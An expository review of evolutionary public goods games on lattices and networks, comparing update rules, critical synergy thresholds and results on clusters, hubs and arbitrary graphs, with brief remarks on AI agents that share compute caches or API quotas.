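# Public goods games on lattices and graphs: whether population structure promotes cooperation, and what this means for AI agents sharing a resource

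## The public goods game on a graph and the rules by which strategies change

The public goods game models a group whose members can each contribute to something that benefits all of them, including those who contribute nothing. Economists run it in laboratories to study free-riding, and biologists use it to model colonies of microbes in which some cells release a useful chemical and others only absorb it. Szabó and Hauert describe a typical laboratory version in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*. Four people receive $10 each and may put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each person leaves with $20. But each dollar a player contributes returns only 50 cents to that player, so someone who cares only about money keeps the $10.

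In the spatial version, players occupy the nodes of a graph, share pots only with their neighbours, and change their behaviour over time, usually by copying neighbours who earn more. Published results conflict on whether this local structure lets contributors survive where they would die out in a freely mixing population. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the rules by which players change strategy. The same question now arises for AI agents that share computing infrastructure, and the answer again depends on how the agents adjust their behaviour.

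### The payoffs

In a group of G players, each cooperator contributes an amount c to a pool and each defector contributes nothing. The pool is multiplied by r, the synergy factor, and split equally among all G players, whether or not they contributed. If g of the players cooperate, a defector earns rgc/G and a cooperator earns rgc/G − c.

Let G = 5, r = 4 and c = 1. Each contribution of 1 becomes 4, which gives each of the five players 0.8. If all five contribute, each earns 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3. If one stops contributing, the defector's payoff rises by 0.2 to 3.2, and each of the other four players' payoffs falls by 0.8 to 2.2. A player gains 0.2 by defecting however many of the others contribute, because contributing 1 returns only 0.8 to the contributor. All five players therefore have a reason to stop, but if they all do, each earns 0 instead of 3.

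This conflict exists only when r is between 1 and G, the dilemma range. If r is below 1, the group gets back less than a contributor puts in, so nobody should contribute. When r is above G, contributors get back more from their own contribution than they put in, and Wang and Su note in *Public goods games on any population structure* that the game may then no longer count as a social dilemma.

Comparisons between models can mislead because different rules for changing strategy respond to different payoff differences. The loss from contributing, 0.2 in the example, is smaller than the gap between a cooperator and a defector in the same group, which is always the full cost of 1. A player working out its own best move should consider the 0.2, while one who copies whoever earned more responds to the gap of 1. At r = 6 the two rules favour different moves, since contributing yields a private profit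 of 0.2 but a defector still earns 1 more than any cooperator in the same group. Wang and Su point out that on a graph where everybody neighbours everybody, copying does not favour cooperation even when r exceeds the size of the whole population.

### Overlapping groups on a lattice

When the game is played on a graph, each player hosts one group made up of itself and its neighbours. A player with k neighbours therefore plays in k + 1 groups, its own and one hosted by each neighbour. On a square lattice where each player has four neighbours, every group has G = 5 members and every player plays five games at once. A cooperator contributes c to each of the five pools. Modellers usually join the lattice's opposite edges so that no player sits on a border.

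Because the groups overlap, a player's money reaches players beyond its immediate neighbours. Diagonally adjacent players are not neighbours, but they share two groups, and players two steps apart in a straight line share one. A player's income on the square lattice therefore depends on 13 players, counting itself, its four neighbours and these eight others. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, say that shared membership effectively links unconnected players, and give this as a reason why group games on lattices behave differently from two-player games on the same ones.

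Papers differ on how to turn five incomes into one score. Perc and colleagues add them up, while Wang and Su take the average. On a lattice where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the choice only rescales the payoffs, but on irregular graphs it can change the results, because a well-connected player belongs to more groups. Some models score each player only in the group it hosts. Szabó and Hauert do this to speed up their simulations and report only minor changes to the dynamics. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (Takiguchi and Nemoto, 2026) also does this, so its thresholds do not carry over directly to the five-game version.

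A small example will serve for all the update rules below. Picture a six-by-six lattice, 36 players, with its opposite edges joined. Everyone in columns 1 to 3 cooperates and everyone in columns 4 to 6 defects. Again r = 4 and c = 1. A cooperator in column 3 belongs to one group with five cooperators, three groups with four, and one group with a single cooperator. That makes 18 contributions, worth 0.8 each to this player, less the 5 it paid in: 9.4 over five games, or 1.88 on average. The same count for the other columns gives these average payoffs:

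| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Average payoff | 1.88 | 2.68 | 1.88 | 1.12 | 0.32 | 1.12 |

The layout favours the cooperators, since even those at the boundary with the defectors have three cooperating neighbours. A lone cooperator among 35 defectors would earn −0.2, and its four neighbours would earn 0.32 each.

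### Rules for copying

Most of the literature uses a copying rule, meaning any rule by which a player adopts another player's strategy, with successful players copied more often. Biologists speak of birth and death, but the same steps also describe social learning, in which a player drops one habit and picks up a neighbour's.

The rules use fitness, which is the payoff adjusted for how much the game matters. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) defines it as 1 − w + wP, where P is the payoff and w lies between 0 and 1. Selection is strong at w = 1, where fitness equals payoff. It is weak when w is close to 0, because everyone then has nearly the same fitness and the game has only a small effect on which strategies spread. The usual defence of weak selection is that many things besides one game affect how well an individual does. Weak selection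 also makes the mathematics tractable, which may explain its popularity equally well.

Under **death-birth updating**, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. Suppose a defector in column 4 dies. Its neighbours are a cooperator in column 3 with a payoff of 1.88, two defectors in column 4 with 1.12 each, and a defector in column 5 with 0.32. Under strong selection, the cooperator wins the place with probability 1.88/4.44, or about 42%. With w = 0.01, its probability is 25.2%, barely above the 25% it would have if all four neighbours were equally likely to win. The dead player's own payoff doesn't affect the outcome. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* describes the rule in social terms, as a random individual reconsidering its strategy and picking among its neighbours' strategies in proportion to their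 fitness.

**Birth-death updating** reverses the order. First, one of the 36 players reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and then its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The payoffs on the lattice add up to 54, so under strong selection a given cooperator in column 3 reproduces with probability 1.88/54, or 3.5%. Its offspring replaces the defector to its right one time in four. Both rules choose the player to be replaced without regard to its payoff, but under birth-death updating the whole population competes to reproduce, while under death-birth updating only the dead player's neighbours do. The two rules have almost the same effect in a population without structure, but Ohtsuki and colleagues found that they can lead to very different outcomes on graphs.

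Under **pairwise comparison**, also called the Fermi rule, a random player x looks at one random neighbour y and adopts y's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp[−(P_y − P_x)/K]). Szabó and Tőke used this formula for a two-player game in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, and it has since become standard for public goods games on lattices. The noise K sets how large the payoff difference P_y − P_x must be before players reliably act on it. Suppose a defector in column 4 looks at the cooperator in column 3, whose payoff is 0.76 higher. The defector switches with probability 99.95% if K = 0.1, and 52% if K = 10. At K = 0 players copy a neighbour only if that neighbour earned more. As K grows without limit, payoffs stop mattering, so large K is this rule's version of weak selection.

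These rules have many small variants. In the model used by Perc and colleagues, the chosen player passes its strategy to a neighbour instead of copying the neighbour's. In what Ohtsuki and colleagues call imitation updating, a randomly chosen player either keeps its own strategy or adopts a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. This resembles death-birth updating with the player's own strategy added as a candidate. The addition helps defectors, because a defector at the edge of a cluster tends to do well and so tends to keep its strategy.

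### What it means for selection to favour cooperation

Copying cannot bring back a strategy that has vanished, so without mutation a finite population eventually consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. The fixation probability of cooperation is the chance that a single cooperator, placed at random among N − 1 defectors, starts a lineage that takes over the population.

If payoffs had no effect, one of the N original players would still eventually become the ancestor of everybody's strategy. A first cooperator placed at random would have a 1/N chance of being that player, which is 2.8% on the 36-player lattice. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues used this probability as a benchmark for games in populations without structure in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. The work on graphs adopted the same benchmark, so selection favours cooperation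 if the fixation probability exceeds 1/N. The critical synergy factor, r*, is the value of r above which that happens for a given graph and update rule.

A fixation probability of 3% on the small lattice would count as selection favouring cooperation, even though the cooperator's line would die out 97 times in 100. Under weak selection, fixation probabilities are so close to the benchmark of 1/N that Wang and Su repeat each simulation between a million and a billion times to detect the difference. Cooperation can also pass this benchmark without having a higher fixation probability than defection. In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) call a strategy "beneficial" if its fixation probability is above 1/N, and "favoured" only if that probability is higher than its rival's. Depending on the game, both strategies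 can be beneficial, or neither.

Studies under strong selection mostly measure the share of players who still cooperate once that share has settled. They start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors placed at random on a large lattice (Perc and colleagues advise 200 to 1,600 players on a side). The two strategies can then coexist for as long as the simulation runs. Finding that cooperators survive above some value of r is therefore different from finding that selection favours cooperation above some value of r, and the two values need not agree.

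### Agents that learn from their own reward

An own-reward learner copies nobody. It acts, sees what it earned, and adjusts.

The simplest kind of learning agent has a policy, which in this game is the probability p that it contributes. Policy-gradient methods shift the policy towards actions that brought more reward than usual. In a standard form, p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), where θ is an adjustable number, and after each round the agent adds η(R − R̄)(a − p) to θ. Here R is the reward just received, R̄ is the average of recent rewards, η is a small step size, and a is 1 if the agent contributed and 0 if it did not. An agent with p = 0.5 that contributed and earned 2.2, against a recent average of 2.3, will lower θ slightly and contribute a little less often.

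Q-learning keeps a table of values instead. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, set out the usual scheme. For each situation s that the agent can tell apart and each action a, the table holds Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that will follow. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest value, and with a small probability ε it picks at random, so that it keeps testing alternatives. After acting, it replaces the old entry with

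(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [reward + γ × (best value available in the next situation)].

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience overwrites old, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight future payoffs get. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0, an agent that valued contributing at 2.0 and then earned 2.2 from it raises that value to 2.02. The modeller must also decide what counts as a situation. It may be only the agent's own last move, or it may include how many neighbours contributed. According to Zheng and colleagues, this choice strongly affects what the agents learn.

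A player that copies its neighbours must see what they did and what they earned. A player that learns from its own rewards can do so without either, and the graph then affects it only through the pools it shares. Because such learners keep experimenting, full defection is no longer permanent. Fixation probability has no direct meaning for them, so researchers report how often they contribute after long training. People seem to use both methods, and Zheng and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices.

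### Public goods and common-pool resources

Everything so far concerns a public good, which exists only if somebody contributes to it. An example is a cache of checked results that software agents maintain together. Each agent can use processor time to verify entries, and all of them can read the cache without leaving less for the others. The cache goes stale if the agents leave the verifying to each other.

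A common-pool resource already exists, and whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others. Suppose ten agents share an allowance of 1,000 calls a minute to an outside service. No agent has to contribute anything to create the allowance, but if several make 300 calls each, the service refuses requests and everyone's work stalls. Here an agent cooperates by limiting its calls and defects by making too many.

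The copying rules used in the public goods game can also be applied to shared resources, but the payoff function can't. *Coevolution of Resource and Strategies in Common-Pool Resource Dilemmas* (2024), for instance, applies a version of the Fermi rule to users of a shared resource. In the public goods game, a player's income depends only on who contributes in the current round, whereas overusing a stock that regrows slowly, such as a fishery, reduces what everyone can take later. Overusing a call allowance that refills every minute has no effect after the refill. We can therefore infer little about a shared quota from a result about r in the public goods game until we specify how an extra call affects the other users, and when.

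## The case that population structure promotes cooperation

In a freely mixing population, a cooperator's contributions reach cooperators and defectors alike. On a graph, strategies spread by copying between neighbours, so nearby players often share a strategy, and a cooperator contributes to pools that mostly benefit other cooperators. Supporters of network reciprocity argue that this advantage can outweigh the cost of contributing, and have shown it with payoff counts, simulations and, more recently, exact conditions for any graph.

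### How clusters protect cooperators

In 1992, Nowak and May published an influential demonstration using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game, on a square lattice. *Necessity and Chance* describes their version, in which two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b (more than 1) from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. Each player plays its eight neighbours and also itself, on the view that a "player" may be an organised group. Each site then goes to the highest scorer among its owner and the owner's neighbours.

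A cooperator deep inside a cluster scores 9. One on a straight edge scores 6 because three of its neighbours defect. A defector just across the edge touches three cooperators and scores 3b. The defector earns more per cooperator it meets, but it meets fewer of them, so cooperators take its site if b is below 2. Defectors do better at the corner of a block of defectors, where each touches five cooperators and scores 5b. That is more than even an interior cooperator scores if b is above 1.8.

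When b is between 1.8 and 2, clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors grow into each other and the pattern never settles. Yet the share of cooperators stays near 0.318 from almost any starting arrangement. Nowak and May later placed players irregularly, let chance affect who won a site, and updated players one at a time. Cooperators still persisted over a broad range of b.

The same kind of count works for the public goods game. The table gives players' total incomes from their five games on a large square lattice, with groups of five and c = 1.

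| Player | Income | Income at r = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator deep inside a cluster | 5r − 5 | 12.5 |
| Cooperator on a straight edge | 3.6r − 5 | 7.6 |
| Defector just across that edge | 1.4r | 4.9 |
| Lone defector surrounded by cooperators | 4r | 14.0 |
| Cooperator beside the lone defector | 4.6r − 5 | 11.1 |

Along a straight edge, a cooperator earns more than the defector facing it once r passes about 2.3, less than half the group size. But a lone defector inside a cluster of cooperators earns more than its neighbours until r passes 8.3. Cooperators therefore gain ground along straight boundaries and lose it wherever single defectors get in, and we can't tell from the payoffs alone which effect is larger. The payoffs do give a lower limit on the r at which cooperators can survive. Takiguchi and Nemoto, who score each player only in the group it hosts, compare a cooperator with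 one defecting neighbour to a defector with one cooperating neighbour. If the defector still earns more, cooperators die out. With four neighbours, this happens whenever r is below 5/3.

### A rule for two-player games

Ohtsuki and colleagues turned the cluster argument into a simple inequality. In their game a cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours, and each neighbour receives b. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, on a graph much larger than k, selection favours cooperation if

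b/c > k.

In the model, a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacant place. The previous occupant affected both equally, so only each one's other k − 1 neighbours matter. Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, which tracks how often each strategy sits beside the other and ignores larger patterns, to calculate that the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. That neighbour provides a benefit of b, and the cooperator's total cost is ck, so the cooperator has the higher payoff when b exceeds ck. With four neighbours and a cost of 1 per neighbour, each act of help must be worth more than 4 to the recipient.

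To check the rule, they simulated populations of 100 and 500 on rings, lattices and several kinds of random network, with a million runs for each setting. The rule fitted well, and better in the larger population. The simulations suggested that b/c must exceed k, but that this is not always enough, especially on irregular networks with ten neighbours per player. Allen and Nowak (2014) reported in *Games on graphs* that exact methods later confirmed the rule, and gave new proofs for graphs that look the same from every node.

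Ohtsuki and colleagues compared their rule to Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection can favour helping a relative if b/c exceeds 1 divided by the degree of relatedness. A player with few neighbours resembles an animal among close kin because each one's fortunes depend heavily on those around it. Their rule depends on death-birth updating. Under birth-death updating, the same calculation shows that selection never favours cooperators.

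In this two-player game, a cooperator gets nothing back directly from what it gives. In a public goods game, part of each contribution returns to the contributor and part reaches players two steps away, so the condition b/c > k does not apply unchanged.

### Public goods games on lattices

Simulations under strong selection provide the most direct evidence that a lattice can sustain contributions to a public good. In *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) ran the game under the Fermi rule on lattices of 400 to 1,600 players a side, for up to 100,000 update rounds.

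For groups of five at an intermediate noise level, *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) gives the two thresholds as 3.74 and 5.49. Cooperators die out below the first, coexist with defectors between the two, and eliminate the defectors above the second. A control experiment in *Cooperation in regular lattices* (2022) confirms that cooperation can survive with r below G because neighbourhoods are fixed. When the simulation constantly reshuffled who played with whom, clusters could not form, and cooperation survived only if r exceeded G.

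At this noise level, the lattice therefore keeps cooperators alive between r = 3.74 and r = 5, as the cluster argument predicts, even though contributors in that range get back less from each contribution than they put in. Cooperators don't eliminate defectors until r = 5.49, which is outside the dilemma range because r exceeds the group size and contributors get back more than they put in.

Szolnoki and colleagues also compared groups of five with groups of two on the same lattice. In the larger groups, cooperators survived at a lower ratio of r to G but needed a slightly higher ratio to take over completely. In groups of two, cooperators did best at an intermediate level of noise, and the advantage of the lattice vanished when noise was absent or overwhelming. In groups of five, cooperators survived at lower values of r as noise decreased. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute this difference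 to the indirect links that shared groups create between players, which make a square lattice behave like one containing triangles of mutual neighbours. They found the same change on a honeycomb lattice and on random graphs with four neighbours per player. On a triangular lattice, which already has such triangles, larger groups did not change the effect of noise in this way.

### Networks with hubs

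Players on a lattice all have the same number of neighbours. Santos, Santos and Pacheco argued in 2008 that cooperators do better still when this number varies widely, as in a scale-free network, where most players have few neighbours and a handful of hubs have very many.

Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public goods game on complex networks*, explain how hubs, the players with many links, can promote cooperation. A hub plays many more games than its neighbours and usually earns more, so they tend to copy it. If the hub defects, its neighbours stop contributing and its income collapses. If it cooperates, its neighbours contribute and its income rises, which makes others still more likely to copy it. Over time, cooperators come to occupy the hubs, and any remaining defectors are players with few links.

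Manfredi and colleagues re-ran this kind of model with 1,000 players who had four neighbours on average. Half of the players cooperated at the start. Each player compared its earnings with those of one random neighbour and copied that neighbour only if it had earned more. On a scale-free network, cooperators died out at r = 2. At r = 3, some runs ended in full defection and others in high levels of cooperation, and from r = 4 every player ended up cooperating. The results were similar on a ring where everyone had four neighbours, except that from r = 4 a few defectors always remained, because an isolated defector earns more than any cooperator beside it.

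Santos and colleagues found a clear advantage for the scale-free network over the ring, but this advantage tended to disappear in the longer runs of Manfredi and colleagues. Hubs may therefore speed up the spread of cooperation more than they change its final level. The mechanism also depends on players choosing whom to copy by payoff alone. When Manfredi and colleagues made players partly follow the majority around them, hubs began to copy their poorly connected neighbours, and cooperation on the scale-free network fell sharply at r = 3.

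### A theory for any graph

Simulations cover one graph at a time, and earlier formulas for public goods games applied only to graphs where every player has the same number of neighbours. Wang and Su derived the critical synergy factor r* for any graph under weak selection. They first calculated which players are likely to share a strategy when payoffs have no effect, then determined whether a small effect of payoffs would increase or decrease cooperation.

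Take two players, i and j, and trace each one's strategy back to the neighbour it came from, then to that neighbour's source, and so on. The two lines of descent wander over the graph at random until they meet at a common source. The expected time until they meet is the coalescence time τ_ij. A short time means that the two players probably have the same strategy. The times satisfy

τ_ij = 1 + ½ (average of τ_jl over i's neighbours l) + ½ (average of τ_il over j's neighbours l),

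with τ_ii = 0. There is one such equation for each pair of players, and a computer can solve them all together even for fairly large graphs.

The second step compares costs and benefits when i and j compete to be copied. They differ in what they pay only if one cooperates and the other defects, and the chance of that is proportional to τ_ij. On the benefit side, suppose player m contributes to a pool from which i draws. This raises i's income whatever i's strategy is, so it helps cooperation only if m is more likely to share a strategy with i than with j. The difference τ_jm − τ_im measures this. Averaging it over the members of each group i belongs to, and then over those groups, gives a quantity that Wang and Su call Υ_ij. Selection favours cooperation when

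r > r* = (average of τ_ij) / (average of Υ_ij).

Both averages cover pairs of players who compete with each other, and give more weight to well-connected players. Competitors are neighbours under pairwise comparison, but under death-birth updating they are two steps apart, because both are neighbours of the same vacant place.

#### The star graph

A star, with one hub joined to n leaves and no links between the leaves, is the simplest example of the method. Under death-birth updating, a leaf that dies is always replaced by the hub, its only neighbour, whatever the hub earned. Payoffs therefore matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete to replace it.

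Each leaf belongs to two groups: its own, which contains only itself and the hub, and the hub's, which contains everyone. In the hub's group, all leaves receive the same share, so a cooperating leaf earns 1 less than a defecting leaf because it contributes 1. In its own group, a cooperating leaf also contributes 1 but gets back r/2 from that contribution, and whatever the hub puts in adds equally to every leaf's income. Over both games, a cooperating leaf earns r/2 − 2 more than a defecting leaf, which is positive when r exceeds 4.

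The general formula gives the same number. For a pair of leaves, the hub's group adds nothing to Υ, because both leaves belong to it and are equally related to its other members. In a leaf's own group, the hub is equally related to both leaves and cancels out, so only the leaf's own contribution remains, which is half of τ. Averaged over the leaf's two groups, this is a quarter of τ, so r* = 4 for any number of leaves. Under pairwise comparison and birth-death updating, r* approaches 4 as the star grows. With nine leaves, it is 4.6 under pairwise comparison.

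Those who argue that structure promotes cooperation find this result striking because the star could not produce cooperation at all in two-player games. The result also shows that large groups need not hinder cooperation. On a square lattice with eight neighbours per player, r* is about 5.8 under death-birth updating, while on a star it stays at 4 even if the hub's group has a thousand members.

Joining stars together lowers r* further. These are the limits for large graphs when players average their payoffs over their games:

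| Graph | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|
| Single star | 4 | 4 |
| Two stars with linked hubs | 2.67 | 1.82 |
| Many stars, all hubs linked | 2 | 1.33 |
| Hub with pairs of linked leaves ("ceiling fan") | 5.25 | 3.38 |

If players instead add up their payoffs, r* for two joined stars under death-birth updating falls towards 1, its lowest possible value, as the number of leaves grows. To see why, suppose one star consists entirely of cooperators and the other entirely of defectors. The cooperating hub earns r − 1 in each of its leaves' groups, which adds up to a large payoff when there are many leaves. The defecting hub earns r in total, from the two groups it shares with the other hub. The cooperating hub is therefore much more likely to spread its strategy across the link. However, r* falls slowly, and with nine leaves on each hub, Wang and Su's formula still gives about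 1.54.

#### Degree, clustering and hubs

Wang and Su calculated r* for about 260,000 random networks of 100 players each. Adding links at random raised r*, so a larger average number of neighbours made cooperation harder, as it does under the rule b/c > k.

To study clustering (how often two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other), they started from a ring in which everyone had four neighbours and rewired links at random. Rewiring destroys triangles, and it raised r*. The effect was substantial only under death-birth updating, where competitors sit two steps apart and a triangle can make them neighbours as well. The effect of triangles also depends on the update rule in the ceiling fan, where linking the leaves in pairs lowers r* under death-birth updating but raises it under pairwise comparison. Under strong selection, Manfredi and colleagues similarly found that rewiring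 5% of the links of their ring was enough to make defection dominant at r = 3, and that cooperators then needed r = 4.

Hubs had a mixed effect in Wang and Su's model. As the number of neighbours became more unequal, r* fell slightly and then rose. In their simulations with about four neighbours per player, the clustered small-world network was best for cooperation, followed by a random network and then the scale-free network. Two differences between the models probably explain much of the apparent disagreement with Santos and colleagues. Wang and Su average payoffs over games, which removes most of the advantage a hub gets from playing so many of them, and one model uses weak selection while the other uses strong selection.

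### Which of these cases are still dilemmas?

Wang and Su make the broadest claim for structure, based on a survey of all 12,111 connected graphs with three to eight nodes. They classed a graph as having relaxed conditions for cooperation if its r* was between 0 and 30. The share of graphs that qualified was 98.64% under pairwise comparison, 99.12% under death-birth updating and 99.06% under birth-death updating. Nearly all the rest had an r* above 30. Only the complete graphs, in which every node is connected to every other, never favoured cooperation.

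Two-player games supported cooperation on far fewer of the same graphs. Under pairwise comparison and birth-death updating, no graph supported cooperation at any ratio of b to c. Under death-birth updating, more than half of the graphs still could not support it, and only 31.65% relaxed the conditions for cooperation. In public goods games, graphs with few links favored cooperation most, and complete or nearly complete graphs favored it least. Among the 11,117 graphs with eight nodes, the star ranked in the top 1% under pairwise comparison and the top 8% under death-birth updating.

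The cut-off of 30 is a problem because no group on an eight-node graph has more than eight members, so once r passes 8 every player gains by contributing, whatever the others do. A graph with an r* of 25 counts as relaxed even though the conflict between individual and group has ended by the time r passes 8. Sparse graphs have the same problem. On a ring of eight players, with groups of three, each player gains by contributing once r passes 3, yet Wang and Su's formula for pairwise comparison gives an r* of 4.2. On the star, a leaf starts to gain by contributing at an r somewhat below 4.

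Wang and Su reply that players who copy their neighbours respond to this private profit only if the graph separates them into different groups. On a complete graph, every defector gains as much from a contribution as the contributor does, so defectors earn more than contributors by the full cost of contributing, however large r is.

A cooperator can earn more than a nearby defector only when players belong to different groups. Even then, players who copy higher-earning neighbours can miss a change that would raise their own payoff. On the square lattice at r = 6, a lone defector among cooperators earns 24 over its five games and would earn 25 if it contributed. Its neighbours each earn 22.6, so it has no higher earner to copy.

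This reply shows that structure matters to copiers even where no dilemma remains. It does not make the survey evidence that almost every graph can overcome a dilemma, because the relaxed class mixes graphs that do so with graphs on which copiers cooperate only once contributing is in their own interest. The joined stars are better evidence. With nine leaves on each hub and payoffs added up, a hub profits from its own contributions only above an r of about 2.3, and a leaf only above 3.4. Under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation from r = 1.54, at which every player still loses by contributing.

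Wang and Su's four empirical networks fit the more cautious reading. They link 16 tribes in New Guinea by alliances, 29 Australian schoolchildren by whom they would like to work with, 69 groups of organisms in the Everglades by who eats whom, and 17 barn swallows by body contact. Across three update rules and both ways of counting income, r* ranged from 1.37 to 2.33 times the average number of neighbours. This threshold is far easier to meet than the one for two-player games, where cooperation among the tribes was either impossible or required b/c to be at least 23 times the average number of neighbours.

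But the tribes have 7.25 neighbours on average, which puts their r* between about 13 and 17, above their average group size of about eight. Wang and Su note that these networks are less favourable to cooperation than regular graphs with the same average number of neighbours. They conclude that network structure alone cannot fully explain cooperation in these societies, and suggest that memory, social norms, punishment and reward also play a part.

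### When space harms cooperation

Even supporters of the cluster mechanism accept that it depends on the game. Hauert and Doebeli showed this in 2004 with the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the road costs c, which is less than b. If both shovel, they split the work and each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither does, both get nothing. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each driver would rather let the other do the work. But if the other stays in the car, a driver does better by shovelling alone than by doing nothing, which isn't true in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

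This change lets cooperators persist without any structure. In a freely mixing population, cooperators do well when rare because they mostly meet defectors, and shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. Their share settles at 1 − c/(2b − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, for example, two thirds of the population cooperate. *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004) reports that when Hauert and Doebeli placed the players on lattices, the share of cooperators tended to be lower than in the mixed population.

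Clusters help in the Prisoner's Dilemma because cooperators earn enough from one another inside the cluster to make up for what they lose at its edge. In the snowdrift game, a player does best by doing the opposite of its neighbour, so cooperating has the greatest advantage over defecting when the neighbours are defectors. Clustering therefore puts cooperators where an extra cooperator adds least. The public goods game as defined here is a many-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each extra contribution adds the same amount to the pool and defecting earns more than cooperating throughout the dilemma range. A shared good that one or two cooperators can supply for everybody is closer to the snowdrift game, and a lattice may then support fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population would.

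## The case that the order of death and birth decides the outcome

On a large square lattice where each player has four neighbours, weak selection favours cooperation above r = 3.57 under death-birth updating, but only above r = 5 under birth-death updating, with the same graph, payoffs and group size. Groups have five members, so the game is a dilemma only when r is below 5, and under birth-death updating the lattice does not help cooperators at any of those values. Some researchers conclude that results about "structure" are largely results about the update rule. *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* argues that the rule should count as part of a population's structure, as important as the graph.

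Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, derived both thresholds for lattices on which every position looks the same. Their short derivation shows where the difference between them arises.

### Whom a cooperator has to beat

A strategy tends to spread if a player passes it on more often than the player loses it. Under birth-death updating, a player reproduces with probability equal to its fitness divided by the population's total fitness. When one of its k neighbours reproduces, the offspring replaces the player one time in k, so the player's probability of being replaced is the neighbours' average fitness divided by the same total. The player's strategy therefore tends to spread if the player earns more than its immediate neighbours do on average.

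Under death-birth updating, a player's payoff matters only after a neighbour has died, and its rivals for the empty place are two steps away.

Both comparisons can be written with random walks. Start at a cooperator and repeatedly step to a random neighbour. Let π(n) be the expected payoff of the player reached after n steps. Selection then favours cooperation if

- π(0) > π(2) under death-birth updating,
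- π(0) > π(1) under birth-death updating.

A two-step walk sometimes ends where it began, which is correct here because the cooperator also competes for the empty place.

### From payoffs to thresholds

Let s(n) be the probability that the player reached after n steps cooperates, and let each contribution cost 1. Averaged over a player's G = k + 1 games, the payoff is

π(n) = (r/G²) [s(n) + 2k s(n+1) + k² s(n+2)] − s(n).

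The factor 2k appears because each neighbour pays into two pools that the player draws on. The k² term covers what the other members of the neighbours' groups pay in, including the player's own contributions.

The next step is to find how quickly s(n) falls with distance. Under weak selection, as in Wang and Su's method, random copying alone sets this pattern. Wang and Szolnoki allow a small mutation rate μ, which cancels out later, and use the relation

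s(n) − s(n+1) = (μ/2) [N p(n) − 1],

where N is the population size and p(n) is the probability that a walk of n steps ends at its starting point. A walk of no steps is still at its start, so p(0) = 1. Nobody is their own neighbour, so p(1) = 0. A second step reverses the first with probability 1/k, so p(2) = 1/k. The value of p(3) depends on how many triangles the lattice contains. It is 0 with four neighbours and 3/64 with eight.

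For birth-death updating, subtract π(1) from π(0) and insert these values. After removing the common factor μ/2, the condition is

(r/G² − 1)(N − 1) − 2kr/G² + (k²r/G²)(N/k − 1) > 0,

which simplifies to

r > r* = (N − 1)G / (N − G).

For death-birth updating, every difference spans two steps. The difference s(0) − s(2), for example, is proportional to N[p(0) + p(1)] − 2, which equals N − 2. The condition becomes

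(r/G² − 1)(N − 2) + (2kr/G²)(N/k − 2) + (k²r/G²)(N/k + N p(3) − 2) > 0,

and the threshold is

r* = (N − 2)G² / [N(G − 1)²p(3) + N(G + 2) − 2G²].

The table gives the resulting thresholds for square lattices, along with those for imitation updating, in which a player's own strategy competes with its neighbours' strategies.

| Neighbours | Group size | Population | Death-birth | Imitation | Birth-death |
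|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 100 | 3.77 | 4.15 | 5.21 |
| 4 | 5 | infinite | 3.57 | 3.95 | 5 |
| 8 | 9 | 100 | 6.41 | 6.89 | 9.79 |
| 8 | 9 | infinite | 5.79 | 6.23 | 9 |

The infinite lattice with four neighbours shows most clearly what separates the two rules. Measured in suitable units, s(0) − s(1) is 1, s(1) − s(2) is 0, s(2) − s(3) is 1/4 and s(3) − s(4) is 0. A cooperator's advantage over its rivals is then

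- birth-death: (r/25)(1 + 8 × 0 + 16 × ¼) − 1 = r/5 − 1,
- death-birth: (r/25)(1 + 8 × ¼ + 16 × ¼) − 1 = 7r/25 − 1.

The amount r/5 is what a cooperator gets back from its own contribution. Under birth-death updating, this private return is its only advantage, because its neighbours gain as much as it does from living among cooperators. Above the threshold of 5, a cooperator gets back more than it contributes, so an agent learning from its own reward also gains by contributing. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator has an additional advantage of 2r/25, because its neighbours cooperate more often than its rivals' neighbours do.

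### How much the lattice contributes under each rule

The birth-death formula does not contain p(3), so the lattice's shape affects the threshold only by setting the group size. The formula also applies to a population with no lattice. If N players repeatedly form groups of G at random, a cooperator earns r(N − G)/[G(N − 1)] − 1 more than a defector on average, which is positive when r exceeds the same r*.

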